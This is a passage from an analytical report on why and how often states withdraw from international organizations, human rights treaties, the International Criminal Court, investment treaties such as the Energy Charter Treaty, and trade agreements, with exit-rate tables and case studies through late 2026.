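Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas replied in *On IGO withdrawal by states vs leaders, and exogenous measures for inference* (2021) that their theory was about states rather than leaders. A leader may want to leave an organization, but legislatures, referendums and notice periods can delay or prevent withdrawal. They noted that they had tested executive, government and opposition nationalism separately, using two measures for each. They added that the measures also covered parties of the left and center, and that the study had accounted for economic growth and unemployment.

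The reply addresses the claims about coding and missing variables, but it does not show that nationalist leaders have no effect, because none of the measures isolates the leader. An effect also remains possible in the reanalysis, where the interval for nationalism reaches 2.7. The 2026 brief adds that nationalist and populist governments are much more common than withdrawals and that many of them never leave anything. Both points are true, but they are equally true of states with outlying preferences, and the same research treats outlying preferences as a driver of withdrawal.

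The two sides are answering different questions. Across almost 200 countries over several decades, nationalism in party politics has had no detectable average effect on withdrawal. That average does not show whether a particular nationalist president will take a particular country out, which may be the more useful question for an agreement that depends on a few powerful states.

### The organization's authority

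A second dispute is about whether states leave organizations that have too much power over them. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild distinguish between pooling authority, where governments agree to be bound by majority votes, and delegating it, where they give tasks such as monitoring, enforcement or settling disputes to an independent secretariat. Either way, a government may face policies that it cannot block. The United Kingdom left UNESCO in 1985 after most members had rejected its proposals on how to finance the organization and distribute its projects.

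The study found that pooled authority roughly doubles the odds of withdrawal, and that each additional point on a delegation scale from 0 to 6 raises them by about 18 percent. It describes withdrawal as almost four times as likely at the top of the delegation scale as at the bottom, but its coefficient implies a ratio closer to 2.7. Pooling predicted withdrawal both during and after the Cold War, while delegation did so only afterward.

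Their further claim, that authority drives out democracies more than autocracies, is less well supported. The main model has no term that lets the effect of authority differ between the two. In a logistic model, the same multiplier produces a bigger change in probability when the starting probability is higher, and democracies start with a higher probability of leaving. At least part of the difference therefore comes from the form of the model.

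Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note in their 2024 article that Dijkstra and Ghassim found no relationship between an organization's authority and withdrawal. In their 2026 brief, they report testing for a link in several ways and finding nothing systematic. They conclude that states do not usually leave as a rebuke to intrusive organizations.

Some of the disagreement comes from method. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild compared individual memberships and built their own measures of authority to include more organizations, while Dijkstra and Ghassim compared whole organizations and used several existing measures. Authority may also have two effects that partly cancel out, because a strong organization constrains its members but is also worth more to them. The evidence is too weak to forecast confidently whether authority makes exit more or less likely, though the case against majority voting is somewhat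 stronger than the case against inspectors or an independent staff.

### Whether exits spread

The 2019 study listed contagion among the main drivers of withdrawal, while the 2026 brief says that one exit does not usually prompt others. Both can be true, because the regression variable for contagion covers only cases in which the organization's largest economy left the year before. Such cases are rare. In most withdrawals, one state leaves over its own grievance and no others follow.

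When a leading member leaves, the estimated effect on the remaining members is large. If their odds of leaving rise 21-fold, each has a 0.9 percent chance of leaving in the next year from a base of 0.045 percent, or a 2.4 percent chance from a base of 0.12 percent. Any single member is still very likely to stay, but in an organization with 20 remaining members, the chance that at least one leaves within the year is 17 to 38 percent.

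The United Kingdom, for example, withdrew from the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas list eight more states that had left by 2017: first Lithuania and New Zealand, then France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia. A large member's departure can reduce the benefits of membership and leave the others paying a larger share of the costs.

Exits close together may also have a common cause. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission agreed to a moratorium on whaling. Canada left that year, Iceland in 1992 and Japan in 2018, after many failed attempts at negotiation. They were reacting to the same policy rather than to one another. Weyrauch also found that exits from the same organization tend to happen in the same year, but his measure counts all exits from the organization that year, apparently including the one it is supposed to predict.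 That would create some of the correlation by itself.

Other clusters came from one country leaving several organizations at once. Canada withdrew from the World Tourism Organization, the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Exhibitions Bureau after an austerity budget in the early 2010s. The largest clusters followed geopolitical upheaval. Between 1935 and 1940 the Axis powers and several other European and Latin American states left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization. From 1949 to 1952 the Soviet Union and its Eastern European neighbors left a series of global bodies, including the WHO, and formed their own regional ones. In 1979 the Iranian Revolution led to withdrawals from the Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance.

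A chaotic first exit sometimes discourages other states from leaving, because they see what happened to the state that left. After the Brexit referendum, for example, support for European integration rose in the remaining member states.

Most organizations survive the loss of a member. Using data on 532 organizations since 1909, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that withdrawals did not, on average, raise the risk that an organization would cease to operate. Even the departure of several members was not strongly associated with an organization's end, though the exit of founding members did raise the risk. Exceptions include the League of Nations, which had 58 members at its height and 23 when it dissolved in 1946, and the African and Malagasy Coffee Organization, which collapsed in 2007 after its leading states withdrew.

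By contrast, the exit of economically powerful members was associated with a better chance of the organization surviving. The paper's case studies suggest that these exits sometimes led to reform or to the state's return, or left the remaining members in closer agreement. To count as surviving, however, an organization needs only three members, a secretariat and a plenary meeting at least once every ten years. It can meet that standard even if losing a pivotal member has left it unable to do what its founders wanted.

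### Threats, revoked notices and returns

By some calculations, states carry out about 10 percent of their threats to withdraw. The rest include both bluffs and threats that states dropped because they got what they wanted. In 2018 President Trump threatened to leave NATO. The allies moved faster on their existing promise to spend 2 percent of national income on defense, and the United States stayed.

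In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver one another's mail, because it considered its costs too high, especially compared with China's. The members agreed to terms that lowered those costs, and the United States canceled its withdrawal before the notice period ended.

If 90 percent of threats to withdraw are not carried out, about 10 percent end in withdrawal, far above the yearly rate of one in 2,200 for memberships in general. A threat is therefore a serious warning, even though the state will most likely stay. Governments have a reason not to threaten too often, since other members would stop believing them.

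About half of the states that withdraw from an international organization later rejoin it. The Netherlands left the International Whaling Commission in 1959, returned in 1962, left again in 1970 and returned again in 1977. The United States announced its first withdrawal from UNESCO in 1983, under President Reagan. It returned in 2003, after UNESCO had cut its budget and changed its hiring policies, and when the Bush administration wanted international support for the Iraq war. It left again in 2018, citing bias against Israel among other complaints, and returned in 2023, partly to keep China from gaining influence in its absence.

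More than half of exits may prove temporary, because states that left recently have had little time to return. But the two American absences lasted many years. An organization that runs cultural programs can wait that long for a member to return, while an agreement to prevent something may fail much sooner.

### The US announcement of January 2026

On January 7, 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum on withdrawing the United States from 66 international bodies. Countries worldwide normally make a combined three or four withdrawals a year, so counting every body on the list as an exit would add almost two decades' worth in a day.

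Few of the 66 would belong in such a count. The United States is a member of about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations, and only a handful are on the list, including the International Tropical Timber Organization, the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, the Colombo Plan Council and a center for the preservation of cultural property. About half of the 66 are UN bodies, including four regional commissions of the same UN council. Some, such as the United Nations University, have no member states, so there is no membership to give up. Most of the others are forums, coalitions, funds and programs that do not meet the definition of an organization used here. The list omits the UN itself, where the United States has a veto in the Security Council, and the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes.

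When von Borzyskowski and Vabulas published their brief on March 25, 2026, they still described these withdrawals as plans and thought some might never happen. If the United States gave the listed organizations formal notice in January, and the usual notice period of six months to a year applies, the exits would take effect between July 2026 and January 2027 unless it revoked the notices first. The announcement is evidence of what the administration wanted, but the withdrawals cannot be counted as completed exits without checking each organization.

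Recent American cases show how far apart the stages can be:

| Organization | What the United States did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | Threatened to leave in 2018 | Stayed |
| Universal Postal Union | Announced withdrawal in 2018 | Rescinded it and stayed |
| WHO | Announced withdrawal under both Trump administrations | Rescinded the first announcement, then left after the second |
| UNESCO | Announced a third withdrawal in 2025 | Exit due to take effect on December 31, 2026 |
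| 66 bodies | Announced plans to leave in January 2026 | Still plans in March 2026; only a handful are formal organizations with the United States as a member |

The WHO case also shows that revoking a notice may only postpone an exit. A new president revoked the first notice, but his predecessor later returned to office, gave notice again, and completed the withdrawal.

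## Human rights and labor treaties and international courts

Governments have left many human rights treaties, but almost none have left the core United Nations treaties, which set out the rights themselves. In Schmidt's data, 77 human rights treaties lost at least one member through unilateral exit. These include labor conventions, many of them old. Other well-documented exits are from treaties that set up a court or let individuals file complaints.

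### Core treaties, complaint procedures and regional courts

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no withdrawal clause, which is why North Korea's attempt to leave it in 1997 failed. Helfer gives no other example of a state trying to leave a core UN treaty. But some of these treaties allow exit. The usual clause, quoted in Zuccari (2026), *The African States' Practice of Withdrawal*, lets a state leave one year after writing to the UN Secretary-General. Legal obstacles therefore cannot be the whole reason why states stay. A more likely reason is that states can ignore the treaties with little consequence. The expert committees that oversee them cannot force a government to do anything, so a government that violates such a treaty gains little by leaving it.

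Complaint procedures put more pressure on governments. An Optional Protocol to the Covenant lets individuals bring complaints against their own state. In 1997 Jamaica became the first country to leave it, according to Naldi and Magliveras in *Human Rights and the Denunciation of Treaties and Withdrawal from International Organisations*. Because the protocol is a separate treaty, Jamaica could leave the complaint procedure and still be bound by the Covenant.

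Two states have left the American Convention on Human Rights, which has its own court: Trinidad and Tobago, and later Venezuela, which gave notice in 2012 and left in 2013. Zuccari cites Venezuela as a state that used withdrawal to criticize a tribunal's work. In 1999, Peru tried to withdraw from the court's jurisdiction alone, with its legislature's approval, but Helfer classifies the attempt as invalid under international law. Greece's military government denounced the European Convention on Human Rights in 1969, and Greece rejoined in 1974 after the regime fell.

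A state can also limit or end a court's jurisdiction over it without leaving the underlying treaty. Côte d'Ivoire, Benin, Rwanda, Tanzania and Tunisia have all withdrawn the declarations that let individuals sue them directly in the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. A count of treaty withdrawals omits these five decisions, although in Zuccari's view they significantly restricted the court's ability to protect rights. Kenya similarly withdrew its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 2021, near the end of a case about its maritime boundary.

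### Principled exit and the labor conventions

These governments were mostly trying to avoid something a court or committee might do to them, so their exits were pragmatic in Bang-Jensen's sense. She contrasts this with principled exit, in which the likelihood of enforcement does not affect the decision. If states leave to avoid consequences, violators should leave first, whereas if they leave on principle, it should be the states whose own values conflict most with the treaty.

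Bang-Jensen tested the second prediction on early twentieth-century ILO conventions that restricted women's work in the name of protecting them, for example by banning night work in industry. She used survival models, which follow each state from the time it joins and estimate how its characteristics change its chance of leaving, given that it has not already left. States with strong women's and workers' rights were more likely to leave than states with weaker ones. She also conducted 42 interviews with ILO staff and delegates to learn why states denounced the conventions.

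The result is good evidence that exit does not always mean a retreat from rights, but weaker evidence about each government's motives. Several European states gave up the night-work ban in favor of equal treatment under rules they shared as members of the European Community, so some of these exits may have had a single legal cause. States that kept the ban were not necessarily indifferent to women's rights. In poorer countries with weak unions and little regulation of employers, some women feared that lifting the ban would expose them to harassment on night shifts. Hungary does not fit either motive neatly. It ratified a night-work convention in 1936, later violated it on a large scale, and denounced it in 1977 after a long domestic dispute.

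Bang-Jensen also trained software to label treaty texts by how precise they are, how much authority they delegate and how strongly they oblige their parties. Precision and delegation made exit more likely, while obligation, especially a procedure for settling disputes, may make it less likely. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild reached a similar result on delegation for international organizations, though other researchers dispute their finding. Using Eurobarometer opinion surveys from 1999 to 2019, Bang-Jensen found that high political trust goes with more principled exits and fewer pragmatic ones. That evidence is European, so it may not apply to most of the governments that have left international courts, which are outside Europe.

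### Twelve notices to leave the International Criminal Court

The ICC tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, took effect in July 2002, and withdrawal takes effect one year after notice. Twelve states have given notice. Only Burundi and the Philippines have completed their exits; IRIS's *Overview of International Criminal Court investigations since 2002* confirms this for the earlier cases.

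| State | Notice | Outcome | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | October 2016 | Left October 27, 2017 | Prosecutor's inquiry into political violence |
| South Africa | October 2016 | Revoked notice, March 2017 | Failure to arrest Sudan's president |
| The Gambia | November 2016 | Revoked notice, 2017 | Complaints of bias against Africans |
| Philippines | March 2018 | Left March 2019 | Prosecutor's inquiry into drug-war killings |
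| Hungary | June 2, 2025 | Revoked notice just before it took effect | Warrant for Israel's prime minister |
| Niger | June 18, 2026 | Due June 18, 2027 | Coup |
| Burkina Faso | June 24, 2026 | Due June 24, 2027 | Coup |
| Mali | June 24, 2026 | Due June 24, 2027 | Coup; long-running investigation |
| Venezuela | July 2026 | Due 2027 | Investigation; fall of President Maduro |
| Chad | 2026 | Due 2027 | Request from the United States |
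| Nauru | 2026 | Due 2027 | US call to leave |
| Tajikistan | November 20, 2026 | Due November 20, 2027 | Failure to arrest Russia's president |

Bang-Jensen contrasts Burundi with South Africa to study pragmatic exit. She finds that in both cases a particular event had increased the conflict between the state and the International Criminal Court. Burundi's government faced an inquiry into violence in the country. South Africa had hosted African Union meetings in June 2015 that Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, attended while under an arrest warrant from the court. South Africa's government argued that it had a duty to the court to arrest him but also had to grant him immunity under agreements with the African Union.

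Bang-Jensen attributes Burundi's exit to the Rome Statute's precision and the authority it gives the UN Security Council, which made the conflict impossible to reconcile. Once South Africa had decided to stay, it planned to use the statute's dispute procedure to have the International Court of Justice clarify South Africa's duties. Another explanation is that Burundi's leaders could become defendants themselves, while South Africa's had only failed to arrest someone else.

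Domestic law also mattered. Burundi's parliament approved the withdrawal before the government sent its notice. In South Africa, the High Court struck down the government's notice because parliament had not approved it first. Helfer reports that only 43 of 190 written constitutions mention leaving treaties, and 39 of those require the legislature to approve at least some exits.

The Philippine case resembles Burundi's. President Rodrigo Duterte's government gave notice of withdrawal about a month after the prosecutor began examining killings in its war on drugs. Senators asked the Supreme Court to annul the withdrawal because the legislature had not approved it, but the court dismissed their petitions in March 2021, two years after the exit took effect. Duterte was still prosecuted. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026) reports the opening of his trial in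 The Hague on November 30, 2026. The International Criminal Court keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed while a state was a party, which limits what pragmatic exit can achieve once the crimes have happened.

Viktor Orbán's government announced Hungary's withdrawal from the International Criminal Court on April 3, 2025, according to the Assembly of States Parties, the court's governing body. Hungary was not itself under investigation. That month it received Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and did not arrest him. ASIL's *Hungary Withdraws from International Criminal Court* attributes the exit to opposition to the court's warrants for Netanyahu and other Israelis. Human Rights Watch's *EU Should Build on Hungary’s Recommitment to ICC* (2026) recounts that a new government took office on May 9, 2026, and told the UN that Hungary would stay. Parliament had backed the reversal by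 133 votes to 37, Newsday reports. The court welcomed the decision on June 1, one day before Hungary's membership would have ended. The Gambia also revoked its notice after a change of president. In both countries, the one-year notice period gave a new leader time to reverse the decision.

Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali moved to leave the International Criminal Court after changes of government. All three have military rulers who took power in coups between 2020 and 2023 (Africanews, *Niger submits formal bid to leave ICC*, 2026). They announced their withdrawal together on September 22, 2025, but sent their notices only nine months later. Burkina Faso's notice describes the court as "a selective and politicized tool" (United Nations, *Burkina Faso*, 2026).

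The investigation in Mali does not explain the timing of the country's exit well. According to the Coalition for the ICC's *ICC situations and cases*, Mali itself referred the situation to the court in July 2012, during an Islamist rebellion, and it then stayed for more than a decade. The coups changed who might have to answer for crimes, because the investigation also covers the years of military rule. Amnesty International USA says it covers everything from January 2012 until Mali's exit takes effect.

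African governments have tried to leave the ICC as a group before. The African Union discussed a withdrawal strategy in January 2017, after Burundi, South Africa and The Gambia gave notice in 2016, but no other African member gave notice until 2026. Zuccari interprets collective withdrawal as a reaction to "legal imperialism", one state's use of law to extend its power into another. He suggests that the 2016 notices pushed the court to investigate more outside Africa, and he lists Georgia among the new investigations. But the Coalition for the ICC dates the Georgia investigation to January 2016, nine months before the first notice.

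### Pressure from states outside the court

The United States has never belonged to the International Criminal Court (ICC), but its pressure has become a reason for others to leave. In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign against the court and said he would press its 125 members to withdraw. Arab News' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* reports that Chad's foreign minister described a call on July 23 in which a US official asked Chad to reconsider its membership. Four days later Chad said it would leave. In late September, Arab News' *Only Naoero heeds Trump’s call to abandon ICC* (2026) reported that only Nauru had followed President Trump's call, while other leaders rallied behind the court.

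Washington then gave member states more reason to leave. On October 9 it announced sanctions on the whole court, due to start in April 2027. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) describes the six-month delay as an ultimatum to member states, some of which have suggested ways to meet US demands.

Venezuela and Tajikistan are harder to interpret. Venezuela's foreign minister complained of bias against African and Latin American countries. The court was investigating the crackdown on protesters since 2014, but that investigation concerned the government of Nicolás Maduro, who had already lost power (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Venezuela to Withdraw from International Criminal Court*, 2026). His fall did not bring a reversal like Hungary's. Venezuela's parliament had begun moving to repeal the Rome Statute in December 2025, according to *ICC concerned after Chad, Venezuela withdraw*.

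Tajikistan notified the UN of its withdrawal from the International Criminal Court on the day Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, visited, according to Meduza's *On day of Putin’s visit, Tajikistan notifies UN of withdrawal* (2026). In March, the court's judges had found that Tajikistan failed to arrest him on an earlier visit. Libnanews' *Tajikistan notifies withdrawal of ICC* notes that neither the notice nor the official reactions to it establish a link.

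### Exits per party-year

The Rome Statute needed 60 ratifications to take effect and now has 125 parties. Total membership over the 24.4 years to the end of November 2026 is therefore between about 1,460 and 3,050 party-years. The total is probably near the top of that range because most members joined early.

| What counts as an exit | Number | Rate at 3,050 party-years | Rate at 1,460 party-years |
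|---|---|---|---|
| Completed exits | 2 | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Completed and pending exits | 9 | 0.30% | 0.62% |
| All notices | 12 | 0.39% | 0.82% |

The court's rate of completed exits looks ordinary. But states give notice of leaving it at a much higher rate than they do for international organizations, where the comparable estimates, which count announcements, were 0.045 to 0.12 percent.

Neither average would have predicted the number of withdrawal notices in 2026. The court received five notices from July 2002 to the end of 2025, or about one every five years, and then seven between June and November 2026, from 5.6 percent of its members. A forecast based on the court's own first 23 years would also have been far too confident about 2026. Three of the seven states acted jointly, and at least one more acted at the request of a powerful outsider, so the usual assumption that states decide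 independently is badly wrong here.

### Does exposure to enforcement predict exit?

The cases above are a biased sample because they include only states that gave notice of withdrawal. A fair test also needs the states that had as much to fear from the court and stayed. ICC's *The Court Today* (2023) lists 17 investigations. Apart from those in Sudan, Libya and Myanmar, which never joined, they cover the territory of 14 states that are or were parties, including Ukraine, which joined in 2025. The comparison group is the other 113 states that have ever belonged.

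| | States | Gave notice | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation on the state's territory | 14 | 4 | 29% |
| No such investigation | 113 | 8 | 7% |

States with an investigation were four times as likely to give notice of withdrawal as states without one. If investigations made no difference, there would be only about a 3 percent chance of four or more of the twelve notices coming from states with one.

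That comparison overstates the support for the theory, however, because it omits exposed members that stayed. Burundi and the Philippines gave notice during preliminary examinations, the stage before a formal investigation, so every member that reached that stage belongs in the exposed group. At least eight others reached it and stayed: Bolivia, Colombia, Gabon, Guinea, Honduras, Nigeria, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Adding them lowers the share of leavers in the exposed group to 4 of 22, or 18 percent, against 8 percent among all other members. Chance alone would produce that many exposed leavers about one time in eight.

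An investigation on a state's territory is also a crude measure of what its government has to fear. Ukraine's government welcomes an inquiry into Russian crimes, and Mali's government asked for one into a rebellion. Investigations threatened people in or near power in perhaps four states (Burundi, Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela), and three of those four gave notice of withdrawal. This supports the idea of pragmatic exit better than the wider comparison does, but the cases were classified after the outcomes were known, and Venezuela fits only loosely because Maduro had already fallen.

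Warrants for foreign leaders are another form of exposure. South Africa, Hungary and Tajikistan each gave notice of withdrawal after hosting a wanted leader without arresting him. Jordan and Mongolia also hosted wanted leaders without arresting them, but remain members. Kenya is the clearest exception among the states under investigation, because it never gave notice even though the court brought proceedings against its president, Uhuru Kenyatta, and his deputy, William Ruto.

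## Trade and investment treaties

Investment treaties should show whether states leave treaties that become too burdensome, because part of the burden is legal claims by investors, which researchers can count. With trade agreements, a government under pressure might instead stay in the treaty and break its rules.

### How claims reveal a treaty's cost

In a bilateral investment treaty, two states promise to protect each other's investors, for example by treating them fairly and not taking their property without compensation. An investor that believes the host government has broken these promises can take it to international arbitration, and the arbitrators can order the government to pay compensation.

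The promises in investment treaties are broad, so a government may learn what they cover only when an investor sues. Many developing and formerly communist countries signed these treaties hastily in the 1990s, and their negotiators often did not study the wording. South Africa learned this when European investors challenged its black economic empowerment rules for mining. The two sides settled, but the claim led the government to rethink its investment treaties.

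A government pays legal costs even when it defeats an investor's claim. The Ecologist's *The legal block on climate action*, an article hostile to arbitration, cites a report by the UN special rapporteur David Boyd that puts the average legal bill at $5 million. The average award in published fossil fuel cases was $600 million. *World Investment Report 2026*, from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, counts 1,463 investor claims in total, including 56 new ones in 2025.

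### Claims and renegotiation

Haftel and Thompson (2018) tested whether claims lead governments to renegotiate. They followed 2,043 bilateral investment treaties from the year each took effect until the parties revised it or 2010. They counted amendments and replacement treaties as renegotiation, and found 177 cases. Their main model was a Cox proportional hazards model, a survival model like those Bang-Jensen used for the labor conventions.

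States that had recently faced claims were more likely to renegotiate. The model predicts that about 15 percent of treaties would change within thirty years if their parties faced no claims, and about 25 percent if their parties had faced at least three in the previous three years. Spread evenly, these are yearly chances of about 0.5 and 1 percent. The result held when Haftel and Thompson used other statistical models and when they left out each treaty's first nine years, when many treaties do not yet allow exit.

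Claims against other countries had no such effect, which suggests that governments learn mainly from their own cases. Joining the European Union (EU) mattered about as much as facing claims. Within thirty years, 28 percent of treaties with a new EU member would change, compared with 16 percent of the rest. Treaties were also more likely to change if they were older or if a government had moved between left and right. Neither a country's transition to democracy nor a narrowing income gap between the parties made a detectable difference.

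These results support the idea that governments react to costs they did not foresee, but governments do not always renegotiate to weaken investor protection. China gave foreign investors stronger protection after the number of claims rose worldwide, because its own companies were investing more abroad. Germany added arbitration to many older treaties that lacked it. The study is also observational, and hostility to foreign investors may lead a government both to provoke claims and to want a weaker treaty.

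Thompson, Broude and Haftel (2019), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*, studied how states change their investment treaties. By then, states had renegotiated or terminated about 300 agreements. The study links investors' claims against states to terminations and to revisions that give governments more room to regulate.

### How often states end investment treaties

States renegotiated investment treaties far more often than they ended them. Haftel and Thompson found only 31 terminations by 2010, about half unilateral and half by mutual consent. In another 13 cases, a free trade agreement with an investment chapter replaced the treaty.

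Their figures give a rough exit rate. The 177 renegotiations made up 0.6 percent of the yearly observations, which implies about 29,500 treaty-years. Fifteen or sixteen unilateral terminations over those treaty-years amount to about 0.05 percent a year. Because either party could have ended each treaty, the rate per party-year is about 0.03 percent. That matches the estimate for unilateral exits based on Schmidt's multilateral data, but a single exit is enough to end a bilateral treaty.

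Terminations of investment agreements have become much more common since 2010. UNCTAD counts at least 600 by the end of 2025, or about 23 for every 100 agreements then in force (2,661). This total includes agreements that were replaced or expired, and it covers broader economic agreements as well as bilateral investment treaties.

Much of the increase came in waves, and a few decisions account for a large share of the total. Third World Network (2018), citing UNCTAD, reported that 22 terminations took effect in 2017, more than the 18 new agreements that year. India was responsible for 17 of the terminations, and Ecuador sent 16 termination notices, also in 2017. According to UNCTAD, a larger wave followed in 2020–2022, when EU members jointly ended investment treaties with one another.

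Outside the waves, the numbers are small. UNCTAD (2025) found only four terminations in 2024. The nine in 2025 ended in four ways:

| How the agreement ended in 2025 | Number | Share of agreements in force |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by a new agreement | 3 | 0.11% |
| Terminated by one party | 3 | 0.11% |
| Terminated by consent | 2 | 0.08% |
| Expired | 1 | 0.04% |

Only the three unilateral terminations are comparable to a state withdrawing from a treaty. If all the agreements had two parties, these terminations would amount to a rate of about 0.06 percent per party-year. That would be twice the rate before 2010, but three events are too few to establish a trend.

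The Ecologist reports that Colombia intends to leave investor-state arbitration. The country faces 28 claims, 16 of them over fossil fuel extraction, so the plan looks like a direct response to cost. But arbitration clauses appear in many separate agreements, which Colombia would have to end or change one by one.

### Sunset clauses

Many investment treaties contain a sunset clause, which keeps protecting existing investments for a fixed time after a state leaves. For example, Portugal's exit from the Energy Charter Treaty took effect on February 2, 2025, but the treaty protects investments made before then until February 2, 2045 (Cuatrecasas, *Portugal has formally withdrawn from the Energy Charter Treaty*, 2024).

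A sunset clause delays most of the benefit of leaving a treaty. Suppose each foreign investment in a country lasts 20 years and investors replace one-twentieth of them every year. When the country leaves a treaty with a 20-year sunset clause, the treaty still covers every investment. Four years later, it covers 80 percent of the investments then in the country. Over those four years, the country's exposure to claims averages only 10 percent less than if it had stayed. A government that leaves to escape claims may be out of office before it sees much benefit.

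The clause also weakens a threat to leave, because the other side knows that exit would bring little relief. A state that wants to leave still has reason not to wait, because each year of delay adds a year to the protection of existing investments and brings new ones under the treaty.

States can try to cancel a sunset clause by acting together. On February 18, 2026, the EU and all its members except Hungary signed an agreement on the Energy Charter Treaty. According to Mondaq's *Intra-EU Energy Arbitration After Komstroy*, they agreed that the treaty's sunset clause has no effect between them and that its arbitration article never applied to disputes within the EU. The French government had already taken a similar position on its exit. Investors from outside the EU keep their protection, and some arbitrators have continued to hear cases between EU investors and EU states even though the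 EU's top court has ruled against such arbitration. A government can therefore gain more by leaving with others than by leaving alone, but how much more depends partly on tribunals that governments do not control.

### The Energy Charter Treaty

States created the Energy Charter Treaty to promote energy cooperation after the Soviet Union collapsed. It took effect in 1998 and protects foreign investment in energy, including fossil fuels. By December 2023, investors had brought 162 known cases under it, about 70 percent of them within the EU, according to Mondaq's *What Options Remain For Investor-State Arbitration Under The ECT?*.

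Almost no parties withdrew from the Energy Charter Treaty for most of its history. Italy gave notice of withdrawal in 2014, and no other party did so for eight years. Russia and Australia announced that they would not become parties, but neither had ratified the treaty, so these do not count as withdrawals.

France, Germany and Poland then gave notice within three weeks of each other in December 2022. The table's dates for the EU and its nuclear body Euratom come from the Portuguese government's *Energy Charter Treaty* (2024). The other dates come from the Dutch Treaty Database's *The Energy Charter Treaty*, Iceland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Notification of Iceland's Withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026), and the Energy Charter Secretariat's *Written notification of withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty* (2025) and later notices on Ireland, Romania and Sweden.

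| Party | Notice | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | December 31, 2014 | January 1, 2016 |
| France | December 7, 2022 | December 8, 2023 |
| Germany | December 19, 2022 | December 20, 2023 |
| Poland | December 28, 2022 | December 29, 2023 |
| Luxembourg | June 16, 2023 | June 17, 2024 |
| Slovenia | October 13, 2023 | October 14, 2024 |
| Portugal | February 1, 2024 | February 2, 2025 |
| Spain | April 16, 2024 | April 17, 2025 |
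| Netherlands, EU and Euratom | June 27, 2024 | June 28, 2025 |
| Denmark | September 3, 2024 | September 4, 2025 |
| Lithuania | August 7, 2025 | August 2026 |
| Iceland | March 6, 2026 | March 2027 |
| Ireland | April 27, 2026 | April 28, 2027 |
| Romania | May 22, 2026 | May 2027 |
| Sweden | October 6, 2026 | October 2027 |

The United Kingdom has also left the Energy Charter Treaty. bb.lv's *Латвия выходит из договора, который защищал энергетических инвесторов* (2026) reports that Latvia's parliament approved withdrawal on October 15, 2026. Finland's government asked its parliament for consent three weeks later. *Finland Proposes Withdrawal From The Energy Charter Treaty* (2026), an article by the Finnish law firm Hannes Snellman, reports that 41 states remained at that point and that seven of them had given notice of withdrawal.

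Based on membership dates, the exit rate rose sharply after 2021. From 1998 through 2021, there was one exit in about 1,090 party-years, a rate of 0.09 percent a year. From 2022 through November 2026, there were eleven completed exits in about 220 party-years, or 5 percent a year. A forecast made in 2021 from the treaty's history would have underestimated the later rate by a factor of more than fifty.

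The EU's official reason for leaving the Energy Charter Treaty was mostly climate policy. In *EU notifies exit from Energy Charter Treaty*, the European Commission said the treaty was incompatible with the EU's climate goals and the Paris Agreement because it protects investments in coal, oil and gas. The other main objection was legal, as the EU's top court had ruled in 2021 that investors from one EU state could not use the treaty to take another EU state to arbitration.

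The parties first tried to reform the treaty. They began talks on modernizing it in 2017, but France and Germany judged the resulting changes too weak. The parties adopted a revised text in December 2024, after many members had begun to leave, and three-quarters of the parties must ratify it before it fully takes effect. This sequence fits von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's account, in which states leave as a last resort after reform fails.

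The number of investor claims against each state does not explain well which states left first. Spain faced more than 50 claims seeking over $11 billion, according to The Ecologist, yet it gave notice sixteen months after France. Latvia and Finland had each faced only two known cases under the treaty when they moved to leave. The reasons states gave for leaving also do not fully match the claims. Many recent cases came from renewable energy investors whose subsidies governments had cut, so the treaty was also costly to states for reasons unrelated to fossil fuels.

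Pressure from the EU better explains the later departures. In January 2026 the Commission opened legal proceedings against the 16 member states still in the treaty, arguing that only the EU had the power to belong to it. Latvia had considered staying in the modernized version but decided to leave. The earlier exits made later ones more likely, both through the EU as a common authority and by weakening the treaty's organization. In 2025 the remaining members struggled for a long time to assemble a quorum to approve senior officials, which Latvia's ministry listed among the difficulties.

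### Leaving trade agreements

No member left the World Trade Organization (WTO) in its first thirty years, although its rules allow withdrawal on six months' notice. Membership averaged roughly 150 over that time, or about 4,500 member-years in total. At the low estimate of the exit rate for international organizations, 0.045 percent a year, the expected number of exits would be about two, and the chance of seeing none would be 13 percent. At the high estimate, 0.12 percent, that chance would be less than 1 percent. The WTO's exit rate is therefore probably below the high estimate, but it could match the low one.

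By 2010, at least one member had unilaterally withdrawn from 121 of the economic treaties in Schmidt's data. Exits from regional trade agreements are uncommon, but Venezuela left the Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, in 2006, and the United Kingdom has since left the EU. A threat to withdraw can also lead to a replacement treaty. After President Trump threatened to leave the North American Free Trade Agreement, the United States, Canada and Mexico negotiated a successor, which took effect in 2020.

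Members have good reason to stay in the WTO. A state that leaves loses its right to the lower tariffs that every other member has promised, and must bargain for access to each market again. These losses grow with the number of members.

### New leaders and trade commitments

A new government can stay in a treaty but stop taking it seriously. Schmidt cites Gray and Kucik (2017) for the finding that new leaders bring new preferences, which change how well their states comply. This finding is about the strength of a commitment rather than formal withdrawal, so it does not contradict the inconclusive evidence on whether changes of government lead states to leave international organizations.

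The type of government may matter too. In *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, McGillivray and Smith (2004) compared trade between pairs of countries before and after leaders changed. Trade stayed fairly constant in democracies, where leaders need broad support to stay in power, but was more sensitive to a change of leader in autocracies, where a small group can keep a ruler in office. Trade flows are only an indirect measure of whether governments keep their promises, because companies may keep trading after a government breaks them, or stop for other reasons.

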